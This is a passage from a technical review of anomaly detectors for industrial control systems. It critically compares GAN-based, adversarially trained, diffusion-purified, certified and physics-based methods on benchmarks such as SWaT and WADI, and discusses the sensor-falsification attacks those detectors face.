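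The penalty on dense regions contributed little to the results. On digits, it lowered the number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but results varied by about ten errors between runs. On photographs of house numbers, more varied samples and a change to the discriminator's objective lowered the error rate from 6.83% to 4.25%. Adding the penalty lowered it only to 4.19%, because the generated images were already unrealistic. Dai and colleagues did not test anomaly detection.

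The need for a density model further weakens the case for using this method in a plant. An engineer who has a good estimate of $p(x)$ can use it as a detector and raise an alarm when it is low. Another drawback is that the generator can place samples among some of the real data without penalty. Dai and colleagues set $\rho$ at the 10th percentile, so the penalty-free region contains the rarest tenth of the real data.

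It may also be impossible to train a generator that covers the entire complement of the real data. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) calls this assumption too strong, because real data occupy a thin surface and the generator would have to fill nearly all the remaining space. Its analysis requires only that some generated samples lie between real ones in the discriminator's feature space. That may be enough to separate two classes of images, but an anomaly detector needs a boundary that encloses the normal data on every side.

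### Several generators that stop early

STEP-GAN interrupts the generators' training without changing their objective. *STEP-GAN* (2020) introduced the method for power systems, and *A step-by-step training method for multi generator GANs* (Adiban, Siniscalchi and Salvi, 2023) extended the tests. The generators train side by side against a single discriminator, rather than one after another. With $n$ generators, the discriminator has $n+1$ outputs, one for real data and one for each generator. It has to identify which generator made a sample, which tends to push the generators towards different parts of the data.

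In each round, the generators together produce one batch of samples, and the algorithm measures the shares of real and generated samples that the current discriminator identifies correctly. It then updates the discriminator, but it updates the generators only if both shares exceed set limits, so that a weakened discriminator can recover first. The generators therefore never quite match the data, and Adiban and colleagues expect the generated samples to cover the same region with longer tails. Training against this slightly wider distribution makes the discriminator sensitive to outliers.

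How much too wide the generator's spread is depends on the limits, which Adiban and colleagues set at 0.9. For a single normally distributed sensor, a generator with the right mean must have a spread about 13 times the real one before a discriminator can recognise 90% of both real and generated readings. For windows of 30 independent readings, 1.4 times is enough. The same limits can therefore produce negatives that are far from the real data on one dataset and close to it on another.

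The main test used measurements and logs from a power system. The attacks opened breakers, disabled relays or injected false values that imitated a fault. The table compares STEP-GAN with a detector based on Dai and colleagues' complement generator, which Adiban and colleagues extended to several generators.

| Generators | Complement GAN: accuracy, F1 | STEP-GAN: accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0%, 0.28 | 65.7%, 0.60 |
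| 2 | 64.7%, 0.31 | 88.2%, 0.84 |
| 5 | 74.1%, 0.55 | 98.7%, 0.95 |
| 10 | 77.5%, 0.61 | 99.5%, 0.98 |
| 20 | 82.6%, 0.67 | 97.4%, 0.94 |

Coverage seems to matter a great deal, but the results for ten generators and for two can't come from the same test set. With ten generators, the unrounded accuracy and F1 are consistent only if at most 11% of the test cases belonged to the class being detected. With two generators, that share must be at least 32%. Neither share matches the published dataset, in which 71% of the cases are attacks.

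Adiban and colleagues also chose the settings on validation data that included attacks. With ten generators, lowering both limits from 0.9 to 0.6 reduced validation accuracy from 98.6% to 75.0%, so plant operators who had to guess the limits might get a much worse detector. In a fairer test, Adiban and colleagues reused the chosen settings on seven datasets from fields such as health and finance. STEP-GAN's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a variational autoencoder and 0.66 for the original complement GAN. They did not report recall on small manipulations separately from other anomalies in any of these tests.

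### What MTS-DVGAN's losses add

MTS-DVGAN produces no negatives near the boundary, since its contrastive losses treat the altered copies of nominal windows as normal.

On SWaT, Sun and colleagues report that MTS-DVGAN had a precision of 99.0%, a recall of 66.9% and an F1 of 79.9%. MAD-GAN's original best-F1 result, which Abshari and Sridhar list under the name GAN-AD, has the same precision and a recall only about three percentage points lower. MTS-DVGAN's own results varied by more than that between training passes. The gain looks much larger in Sun and colleagues' paper because their own run of MAD-GAN had an F1 of only 22.1%. In a statistical test across the paper's three datasets, almost no two models differed significantly.

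On WADI, recall is 99.5%, precision 96.2% and F1 97.8%. These figures probably treat normal windows as the positive class. Attacks make up about 6% of WADI, but the precision, recall and accuracy of three other detectors in the same table, including MAD-GAN, are consistent with each other only if about 95% of the items were positive. At that proportion, a program that called every window normal would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 97.4%.

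On this reading, MTS-DVGAN caught between 26% and 39% of the attacked windows, depending on whether attacks made up 5% or 6% of the test set. This estimate is uncertain because no share of positives is consistent with the detector's reported accuracy of 94.6%. USAD's figures are consistent with a share of 6%, so the table seems to mix two conventions, and USAD's recall of 15.2% can't be compared with the others.

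How much each component contributes on WADI is just as uncertain. F1 fell to 95.6% without the contrastive losses, 96.6% without the variational encoder and 96.9% without the feature-centre loss, but the program that never raises an alarm scores higher than all three.

Sun and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows the detector but do not test such an attack. They argue that the attacker would first need to learn how the plant's sensors normally behave together, which takes time and effort. In experiments by Erba and colleagues, a small part of the data from normal operation was enough to evade an autoencoder most of the time, which suggests that this obstacle is modest.

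### Recent GANs for SWaT and WADI

A newer design with steadier training has not raised recall on SWaT. *STGAD* (Liao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines a Wasserstein critic with a Transformer, a network that compares all time steps in a window directly. The generator makes ten random candidates for each window, and the residual is measured from the closest one. The threshold comes from validation scores, without test labels. On SWaT, STGAD had a precision of 100% and a recall of 68.8%, even with point adjustment. In Liao and colleagues' run of MAD-GAN, precision was 95.9% and recall was 69.6%.

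TranAD and USAD had the same recall as STGAD. Since point adjustment counts a whole attack as detected if any point in it is flagged, the three detectors probably caught the same attacks and missed the same ones. STGAD's generator is trained with an extra penalty on the distance between each generated window and an independently drawn real one, which pulls the output towards the average window rather than the boundary of normal data. Liao and colleagues also tested the detector with random noise in the training data, but this is weak evidence of how it handles deliberate changes.

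*SAD-GAN* (Bhutani, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weights of the residual and the discriminator's score while the detector runs. It reports 97.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate under 2%, and concludes that the detector finds "minute" anomalies, but the abstract gives no recall. If the accuracy refers to SWaT, where 12% of readings come from attacks, recall could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. If it refers to WADI, recall could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%. Either range would be good for an average over the standard attacks, but an average doesn't show how many minute anomalies the detector caught.

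*An intelligent intrusion detection system for cyber-physical systems using GAN-LSTM networks* (Siddique, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recall. Its generator synthesises attack patterns for the discriminator to learn from. For SWaT, the abstract gives a precision of 93%, a recall of 99%, an F1 of 91% and an accuracy of 87%. These figures are inconsistent, because that precision and recall imply an F1 of 96% and an accuracy above 91% whatever the share of attacks. An F1 of 91% would require either a recall of 89% at the reported precision or a precision of 84% at the reported recall. Averaging the measures over the normal and attacked classes could lower the F1, but an average recall of 99% would require an accuracy of at least 98%. For WADI, the abstract gives an F1 of 82%, but the reported precision of 97% and recall of 75% imply 85%.

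The 99% recall is therefore weak evidence that synthetic attacks help. Siddique and colleagues also describe the method as oversampling a rare class, which normally starts from recorded examples of that class. If the detector trained on attacks like those in the test, its recall would be weak evidence that it can detect new kinds. Siddique and colleagues tested the method on SWaT and WADI but reported no separate result for subtle manipulation.

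### How far boundary samples can reach

Even a generator that worked as intended would leave most of the boundary uncovered. MAD-GAN's windows for SWaT have 150 values. Suppose the nominal data filled a ball of radius 1 in 150 dimensions, and a generator scattered a million samples evenly over its surface. A manipulated window on that surface would typically be about 1.1 from the nearest sample, which is farther than it would be from the centre of the nominal data. In two dimensions, a thousand samples on a circle of radius 1 would leave gaps averaging 0.006.

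Real plants are less extreme, because their sensors move together and nominal windows vary in far fewer than 150 independent ways. A network also generalises between its negatives, so it doesn't need one near every possible manipulation, but it may misclassify manipulations in a direction that no negative covers. The most useful negatives probably break a tight relation between sensors, and a generator that works on a few principal components may be unable to produce them. The review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) adds that generated examples are not guaranteed to resemble the unknown anomalies, and that unstable training makes their quality uneven.

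A tighter boundary also excludes rare normal states. Suppose a cleaning cycle accounts for 0.5% of nominal windows, and 2% of the generated samples fall in the same region. The optimal discriminator's output there is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.02) = 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.5 would make every such window a false alarm. With a new window every 10 seconds, that is about 43 false alarms a day. Weighting the generated samples by $\gamma$ = 0.1, as Fence GAN does, would raise the output to 0.71 and stop these alarms, but any manipulation that resembled the cleaning cycle would also go undetected.

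*BoundAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to directly control how far negatives lie from normal data, without a GAN. It trains a network to reconstruct normal windows, then adjusts the network's parameters until the reconstruction error falls within a chosen band. The slightly wrong reconstructions become the negatives. In one small test with disturbed seasonal patterns, the detector caught 73 of 84 anomalous windows without a false alarm. In another with isolated abnormal points, it caught 48 of 55 but flagged 22 of 326 normal windows (6.7%). The paper uses no plant data and reports no comparison with a detector trained on ordinary negatives, so the benefit of near-boundary negatives is unknown. A designer can also make negatives by perturbing recorded readings.

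Some falsifications lie inside the boundary, where none of these methods can help. In the single-sensor example, the improved discriminator places its boundary at 2 standard deviations from the mean, so it flags 4.6% of normal readings and only 7.3% of readings that an attacker has shifted by half a standard deviation. *OMASGAN* (2021), another method that generates boundary samples, distinguishes anomalies near the boundary from "adversarial anomalies", which also lie close to high-probability data. Placing negatives among the normal data to catch adversarial anomalies would bring back the problem that near-boundary samples were meant to solve.

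## Training on perturbed readings and correcting inputs before scoring

A designer can make negative examples without a generator by slightly changing recorded readings, then train the detector on them. Another approach leaves the training unchanged and corrects each window before scoring it.

### Which perturbed windows count as attacks

Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, solves a min-max problem:

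$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training input, $y$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss of a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$. The inner maximum finds the change $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low under that change. This works for images because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a slightly altered window of sensor readings could be harmless noise or an attack, so its correct label is unclear. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, note that many published defences don't apply to detectors trained without labels.

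With nominal data alone, $y$ is always "normal", so training on perturbed readings teaches the detector to accept everything within $\varepsilon$ of a normal window. For a single sensor, this has the same effect as raising the threshold. Suppose a detector flags standardised readings more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. If it must also accept any reading within 0.5 standard deviations of those it accepted before, its limit moves to 2.5. False alarms drop from 4.6% to 1.2% of normal readings, but recall on readings shifted by half a standard deviation drops from 7.3% to 2.4%.

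Labelling the perturbed windows as attacks has the opposite problem, because many of them look exactly like other normal windows. If half the training readings are normal and half are shifted by half a standard deviation, the best possible classifier gets only 60% right. A classifier can do much better when there are many sensors and the perturbation breaks a tight relation between them. A third option is to perturb recorded attacks and keep their attack label, but most plants have no such recordings.

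### Large perturbations are poor practice for small ones

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, labelled perturbed readings as a separate class. Their original detector for SWaT predicts the next readings with an LSTM and applies a CUSUM test to the prediction errors. It had a precision of 96% and a recall of 86%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced these to 62% and 53% by changing each sensor reading by 1%. These figures and the reported accuracies imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 5% to nearly 50%, so the detector did little better than chance.

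As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained two separate classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). Half of the training data was original and half perturbed. The table gives the neural network's accuracy on SWaT, where guessing would score 50%. In some versions, the attacker also changed actuator states.

| Trained on | Tested on sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | Sensors 1% and actuators | Sensors 10% and actuators |
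|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 99% | 99% | 78% | 96% |
| Sensors, 10% | 50% | 99% | 54% | 64% |
| Sensors 1% and actuators | 50% | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| Sensors 10% and actuators | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues report F1 and accuracy for these tests, from which recall can be estimated. The network trained on 10% changes to sensors had a recall of zero on 1% changes. Its recall was about 28% on samples that combined 10% sensor changes with altered actuators, with almost no false alarms. The network trained on 1% sensor changes had a recall of about 60% on samples that combined the same changes with altered actuators.

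Training on large perturbations, like training on generated negatives far from the normal data, leaves the boundary too far from that data to catch small changes. A boundary that catches small changes usually catches large ones too. The networks trained with altered actuators probably learned to detect unusual actuator states without using the sensor readings.

The random forest trained on 1% changes to sensors reached 99% in all four SWaT tests, but the one trained on 10% changes missed every 1% change. On WADI, the forests scored at least 99% in every test. Training on small perturbations therefore seems worthwhile, although every test used the same perturbation method. The classifiers also detect tampering with normal readings, and Jia and colleagues don't report how well the classifiers work when combined with the original detector.

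Training can be extended to many kinds of perturbation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for images in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*. They estimated the mean and spread of one known kind of perturbation, then varied both for every training batch. The detector had an AUC of 0.993 on an attack left out of training, while four earlier detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.99. The method assumes that unknown perturbations have statistics close to those of the known one, which would not be true of a replay of old readings.

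In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) trained a GAN discriminator to sort inputs into one clean class and five attack classes. They added two stages because they considered the discriminator alone too unreliable. The whole system had an accuracy of 90.7% and an AUC of 0.921. The sensors in the paper's title are cameras, and the test used a collection of small photographs. The test included the same attack types as the training data.

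### Training samples made from the test attacks

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report that a model trained with adversarial samples detected attacks "with 95% accuracy" in SWaT data not used in training. They trained three kinds of classifier on 410,400 normal readings and 112,480 perturbed ones, and tested on SWaT's standard attack file, which has 53,900 attacked readings and 396,019 normal ones.

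| Classifier, best run | Attacked readings caught | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 34,060 | 63.2% | 0 | 95.6% |
| Single decision tree | 31,973 | 59.3% | 65 | 95.1% |
| Random forest | 0 | 0% | 0 | 88.0% |

The paper reports 100% recall for the gradient boosting classifier because it treats normal readings as the positive class. The classifier's false-positive rate of 0.37 is therefore the share of attacked readings it missed. The random forest also has a reported recall of 100%, although it never raised an alarm.

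A recall of 63% with no false alarms would still be a good result on new test data, but Mustafa and colleagues made their perturbed samples from the same attack file they used for testing. The original attacked readings stayed out of training, but altered versions of them may have been included. Many of the perturbed samples may also be altered normal readings, because there are more than twice as many perturbed samples as attacked readings, and exactly a quarter as many as there are readings in the whole file.

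There is no result for the same classifiers trained without the perturbed samples, so the gain from adding them is unknown. The best recall is close to the 66% that a detector would reach by catching only SWaT's ten-hour attack. In its worst run, the decision tree caught 46 attacked readings out of 53,900. None of the test readings was falsified to evade the classifiers, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to evasion.

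### Retraining on the attacks a detector misses

*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo-Defender, a system that alternates between searching for attacks the current detector misses and retraining the detector on its mistakes, rather than using a fixed set of perturbations. The simulated attacker can read the true state of the process and change sensor readings, actuator commands and controller settings. The search favours disturbances unlike those it has already found and also collects false alarms.

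The detector is a small neural network that starts with random weights. In each round it trains on its latest mistakes and a small set of representative earlier examples, which stop it from forgetting what it has learned. An extra loss term penalises a difference between the number of correct decisions on normal data and the number on abnormal data. The algorithm also resets inactive neurons so that the network can keep learning. With all three additions, training on a simulated chemical plant met its stopping condition after 68 recorded runs, compared with 224 without them.

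Hu and colleagues label a change as an attack if it drives the plant into a safety shutdown, and label the data as normal if the plant keeps running normally until a time limit. Harmless sensor drift of up to four standard deviations therefore counts as normal, and the detector learns to ignore it. A slow manipulation that takes longer than the time limit to do damage would also count as normal.

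The detector was tested on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, and on a real robot arm that stacks plastic blocks. It was compared with three networks that predict readings and flag large errors.

| System | Detector | New attacks caught | Runs with a false alarm | Attacked windows caught | Precision on windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 | 36% | 85% |
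| Chemical plant | Prediction networks | 103 of 103 | 36 to 38 of 103 | 97% | 26% |
| Robot arm | Evo-Defender | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 75% | 100% |
| Robot arm | Prediction networks | 5 to 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 7% | 100% |

On the chemical plant, Evo-Defender has the lower recall on both measures, but it would give operators far fewer false alarms. Each run began with five hours of normal operation, so Evo-Defender's seven runs with a false alarm amount to roughly one every three days, compared with about one every 14 hours for the prediction networks. Judging by the accuracy figures, the prediction networks flagged about 35% of normal windows and Evo-Defender about 0.9%. A higher threshold for the prediction networks might have removed much of this difference. The robot arm results are better evidence for the method, because Evo-Defender caught at least 2.7 times as many attacks there with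 equally few false alarms.

The search responds to the detector, so this method is closer to an adaptive test than training on a fixed set of attacks is. But the final test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, and Hu and colleagues warn that they may not cover everything a capable attacker would try. The method also needs a simulator or a testbed, because running it on a working plant would cause hundreds of shutdowns, which no operator would allow.

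### Moving a window to the nearest normal one

Correction before scoring needs no examples of attacks. Let $f(x)$ be the closest window to $x$ among all those a model of normal operation can produce. The anomaly score is the distance between them:

$$\text{err}(x) = \lVert x - f(x)\rVert$$

The reasoning that limits how far a small change can raise such a residual also limits how far it can lower it. If the attacker changes $x$ to $x'$, a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, then

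$$\text{err}(x') \ge \text{err}(x) - \varepsilon$$

If an anomalous window scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.10, an attacker who lowers the score by less than 0.20 still triggers the alarm, even with full knowledge of the detector.

An ordinary autoencoder has no built-in protection against an attacker who disguises anomalies as normal operation. Goodge and colleagues' Approximate Projection Autoencoder starts from the encoder's latent values and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the reconstruction closer to the input. It also divides each sensor's error by that sensor's typical error, so that sensors that always reconstruct badly don't dominate the score. They tested both changes against this kind of attacker on data from a cyber-physical testbed.

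MAD-GAN's search already approximates this kind of projection. FID-GAN uses an encoder instead and loses that protection. Running a few rounds of search from the encoder's estimate would be a sensible compromise.

The guarantee helps only if $\varepsilon$ is small. In the concealment attacks on BATADAL and WADI, the attacker could replace readings entirely. If the replacement is a window the model can produce, its distance from the nearest normal window is zero.

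### Purifying readings with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in many small steps. *FlowPure* (2025) describes the usual way to purify an input with such a model, which is to add random noise to drown out the attacker's changes and then have the model remove both. The repaired input then goes to the classifier.

This works badly in front of an anomaly detector. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, found that the purifier easily removes the anomaly as well, so the detector misses it. Their alternative, AdvRAD, uses a single diffusion model as both purifier and detector. The difference between the two designs is easiest to see with a purifier $P$ and an anomaly score $A$:

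$$A(P(x)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert x - P(x)\rVert$$

Suppose a tank level is 0.5 too high, and the attacker has lowered the reported value by 0.1 to make the anomaly less obvious. A good purifier restores the normal level, so the repaired reading's anomaly score is close to zero, while the distance between the reported and repaired readings is 0.4. Cao and colleagues report strong robustness and competitive detection on industrial benchmarks, but these contain product images, so the result doesn't show that the method works on plant sensors.

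It is hard to choose how much noise to add. *NADD* (2026) notes that purifiers often add little noise to preserve clean inputs, which leaves them weak against strong attacks. But adding more would be a particular problem for detecting subtle manipulation. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model can restore a detail of size 0.1 only if the other readings determine it. Otherwise, normal windows will also differ from their repaired versions by more than 0.1, and the detection threshold has to rise.

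*INTARG* (2026) lists one use of diffusion purification on power-system signals. The method was designed to work within real-time limits, but it was used to classify events. The paper also finds that, in defences for time series, greater robustness often means lower accuracy and more computing time.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The main objection to these defences is that they may stop helping once the attacker knows about them. Jia and colleagues designed their perturbations to fool the original predictor, without accounting for the classifiers added to protect it. An attacker who also knew about the classifiers would look for changes that evade both. The attacker might fail, because the predictor and the classifiers restrict the changes in different ways, but nobody has measured recall against such an attacker.

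*FlowPure* describes a stronger test called DiffHammer, which finds weaknesses in diffusion purifiers that earlier evaluations missed. A purifier that appears robust may therefore only have been tested against weak attacks. There is less evidence for sensor data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) compared five defences against six attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process and proposed combining several defences. The models in that study were trained to recognise known faults, so its results don't transfer directly to a detector trained on nominal data.

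### What a certified bound guarantees

A certified defence gives a mathematical limit on what any attacker can achieve by changing the input while staying within a set distance of the original. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents one for time-series detectors, because adaptive attackers can often get past uncertified defences. The defence works with any trained detector. The detector scores many copies of a window $x$, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and uses a percentile of those scores, such as the median, as the final score.

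Write $h_p(x)$ for the $p$-th percentile. For every altered window $x'$ within an ordinary (Euclidean) distance $r$ of $x$,

$$h_p(x') \ge h_{\underline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With the median, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, $\underline{p}$ is 31%. If at least 69% of the noisy copies of an attacked window score above the threshold, no change of size 0.25 or less can turn off the alarm. A matching upper limit applies to windows that raise no alarm. The detector estimates the percentiles from 1,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

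Liu and colleagues convert $r$ into a limit on the dynamic time warping distance, which compares two series after stretching and compressing time to align them. A pump cycle that starts two seconds late is then still close to the original. For each reading, let $\Delta_i$ be its largest difference from any reading up to four steps away. $R$ is the square root of the sum of all the $\Delta_i^2$, and $M$ is the largest $\Delta_i$. The printed limit is

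$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

if $r$ exceeds $R$, and zero otherwise. A fast-changing signal has a large $R$ and may get no guarantee.

This formula appears too generous. For a window of nine readings with $\Delta_i = 0.2$ each, $M$ is 0.2 and $R$ is 0.6, so with $r = 1$ the formula gives a limit of 0.62. If an attacker moves every reading by 0.35, which is 0.15 beyond the range of its neighbours, the Euclidean distance is 1.05, outside the region the noise test covers. Yet the lower bound that Liu and colleagues use for the warped distance is 0.45, below that limit. Their argument supports a limit of $r - R$, which is 0.4 here. The published limits are probably too large, but the share of windows with some guarantee is unaffected because both formulas reach zero at the same point.

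The tests used three detectors, none of them a GAN, on data that included spacecraft telemetry, computer server data and water data. With one detector, 99.5% of the windows in the water data had a guarantee, and the average limit was 0.189. For a flat signal in a window of 50 readings, that limit covers a constant offset of about 0.027 in one sensor, in the detector's input units. F1 barely changed for this detector, but it fell from 0.78 to 0.55 for another. All the F1 scores use point adjustment.

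Liu and colleagues also attacked the detector COUTA with changes of up to 1.0. On the water data, F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.24 without the defence and was 0.53 with it. On the server data, it fell from 0.58 to 0.25 without the defence and to 0.46 with it. These changes were far larger than the average certified limit, which was 0.070 for COUTA on the water data, so the certificate doesn't guarantee the improvement seen in the experiment. The result would be more convincing if the attack had been designed for the defended detector.

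A certificate guarantees that the decision stays the same, whether or not that decision is correct. This protects alarms already raised by attacked windows, but it also means that any manipulation of a normal window within the certified distance will go undetected. Increasing $\sigma$ usually extends the guarantee for both kinds of window, which makes gross deviations harder to hide but widens the range of subtle manipulations of normal windows that are certain to be missed. Engineers should therefore report certified distances separately for attacked and normal windows.

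The defence takes a lot of computation if the detector has to run a search for each input it scores. If each search takes 300 rounds, as in the smart-meter detector, scoring 1,000 noisy copies of a window takes 300,000 rounds. A detector with an encoder needs only 1,000 passes through its networks, which it can run in parallel.

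## Physical rules, test signals and trusted sensors

A detector still relies on the same sensor readings after it is given new training examples or input correction, and no passive detector can catch falsified data that has the same distribution as data from normal operation. Physical laws, secret test signals and measurements the attacker cannot access add information that readings from normal operation alone do not contain.

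### A mass balance for one tank

Water that flows into a tank must either flow out again or raise the level. For a tank with floor area $a$, the imbalance over a period $T$ is

$$b = a\,[h(t+T) - h(t)] - T\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})$$

where $h$ is the level and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the average flows. With perfect sensors $b$ would always be zero. A GAN has to learn this relation from examples, while an engineer can write it down from the plant's drawings. The relation also holds in operating states that the nominal recording never covered.

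Real sensors make errors, so the check needs a tolerance. The tank in the earlier example has a floor area of 10 square metres, an inflow of 2.0 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1.5, so its level should rise by 50 millimetres an hour. Suppose each level reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and each flow meter has a fixed calibration error, typically 0.02 cubic metres an hour. Over one hour these errors give $b$ a standard deviation of 0.04 cubic metres. An alarm set at three standard deviations then allows an imbalance of up to 0.12 cubic metres, or 12 millimetres of level.

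| Falsified readings | Reported rise (mm) | Reported inflow, outflow (m³/h) | Imbalance (m³) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2.0, 1.5 | 0 | No |
| Level | 200 | 2.0, 1.5 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Outflow | 50 | 2.0, 1.0 | −0.50 | Yes |
| Level, by a small amount | 45 | 2.0, 1.5 | −0.05 | No |
| Level and outflow | 100 | 2.0, 1.0 | 0 | No |
| All three | 200 | 3.0, 1.0 | 0 | No |

An attacker who controls one of the three sensors has to keep its false readings within the tolerance. One who controls two or all three can make the figures agree and pass the check. Balances around neighbouring tanks make this harder because one tank's outflow is the next tank's inflow, so the false outflow of 1.0 would also have to match the next tank's readings.

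The check is useless over a period of one second, because the errors in the level readings are about 200 times larger than the net inflow. A longer period reduces the effect of these random errors but not of the calibration errors. If the reported level rises 8 millimetres an hour too slowly, the imbalance stays within three standard deviations however long the period is. After a day, the true level would be 192 millimetres above the reported one. Estimating the calibration errors from nominal data would allow the check to detect a smaller discrepancy.

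None of the GAN detectors discussed so far checks such a rule. An engineer could add one by calculating $b$ from the original readings, dividing it by its normal spread, and giving the result to the discriminator as another variable. The calculation has to come before any reduction to principal components, because that reduction discards the tightest relations first.

### Linear rules learned from data

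A detector can also learn simple rules without an engineer writing them down. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) reduces the readings to half as many principal components as there are variables, rebuilds the readings from these components and monitors the difference between the original and rebuilt readings. MAD-GAN discards this difference.

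With windows of seven readings, the method had a precision of 92% and a recall of 84% on SWaT. Its F1 of 0.88 was slightly higher than that of any of Kravchik and Shabtai's neural networks. On WADI its F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.37 for MAD-GAN. Part of this advantage may come from Kravchik and Shabtai's removal of variables whose distribution differed between the training and test recordings. An operator could not know about these differences in advance, so they suggest comparing two halves of the training data when no test recording exists.

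### When evasion costs the attacker the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai also tested an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could falsify several sensors. The controller and the detector received the same falsified readings, so the attacker needed readings that would make the controller cause damage but that the detector would still classify as normal.

One test used the SWaT attack in which a falsely high level reading makes a pump drain a tank. When the detector modelled only that sensor, the attacker could keep the reading falsely high without raising an alarm. When the detector modelled one more variable, the readings that avoided an alarm no longer showed a high level, so they would not have drained the tank. An autoencoder gave the same result. When Kravchik and Shabtai limited the falsification to 0.05 in the detector's input units, evasion failed in every experiment.

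Later concealment experiments by Erba and colleagues seem to contradict this, because an autoencoder's recall fell sharply while the disturbance in the plant continued. But the two studies made different assumptions.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Erba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the false readings | Controller and detector | Supervisory computer and detector |
| Causes the damage | The false readings | A separate disturbance in the plant |
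| Detector combines sensor errors by | Taking the largest | Averaging |
| Evidence | Recorded SWaT attacks | Simulated and recorded attacks, and five on a testbed |

The first two differences explain most of the disagreement. If the false readings do not have to mislead the controller, the attacker can make them look normal without weakening the attack. Kravchik and Shabtai consider their weaker attacker more realistic, but their account of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, suggests otherwise. Stuxnet sent malicious commands to the equipment and replayed valid readings to the supervisory system.

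Their experiment also had no plant that could respond. Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that other attacks might succeed and that a real plant might behave differently from the network's predictions. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a detector should receive its readings from the same place as the controller. An attacker who wants to mislead the controller then has to get the same false values past the detector.

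### Conservation laws in a digital twin

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a plant and predicts its readings. Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins*, trained one for SWaT and one for WADI. A convolutional network predicts the next readings from the previous ten, and its training minimises

$$\frac{\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{mass}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{pipe}})$$

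where $y$ is the observed reading, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. $L_{\text{mass}}$ is the average squared imbalance of the predicted levels and flows. $L_{\text{pipe}}$ penalises predictions that violate the Hazen-Williams equation, a standard formula for the pressure that water loses through friction in a pipe. The weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of these penalties. The printed mass balance multiplies the change in level by the tank's volume. For a level in metres, the correct factor is the floor area.

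A second network classifies each sequence of 50 prediction errors as normal operation, an attack on one stage or an attack on several stages. It learns from simulated attacks, so the complete detector does not rely only on data from normal operation. The table shows the results on SWaT when Homaei and colleagues removed each physical rule.

| Training | F1 | False-positive rate | Average time to detection |
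|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 0.894 | 3.3% | 44 seconds |
| Without the pipe equation | 0.864 | 5.8% | 58 seconds |
| Without the mass balance | 0.853 | 6.7% | 62 seconds |

The mass balance halved false alarms and raised F1, which is good evidence that physical rules help a learned detector. A stricter alarm setting lowered the false-positive rate to 1.1%, or about 16 minutes of false alarms a day, but it also lowered F1 to 0.874.

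The physical rules affect only the predictions. The published detection algorithm passes the prediction errors to the second network but does not check whether the reported readings balance. The weight $\lambda$ has an effect only in training, which uses normal data, although Homaei and colleagues increase it when the network is uncertain and argue that this keeps predictions plausible during an attack. A direct balance check at detection time would take almost no extra computation.

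When an attacker with full knowledge of the model could change readings by up to 0.1, F1 fell to 0.847 and the detector missed three of the 36 attacks. With changes of up to 0.3, F1 fell to 0.753 and it missed eight. Homaei and colleagues credit the physical rules for the modest losses, but they don't report the same test without the rules.

They accept that an attacker who satisfies every conservation equation at once would go undetected, but consider this highly improbable because it would require access to all the plant's controllers. For a single tank, though, falsifying two sensors can be enough. The rules also cover only flows, levels and pressures, so a false acidity reading would break none of them. The twin does not use a GAN.

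### A secret test signal

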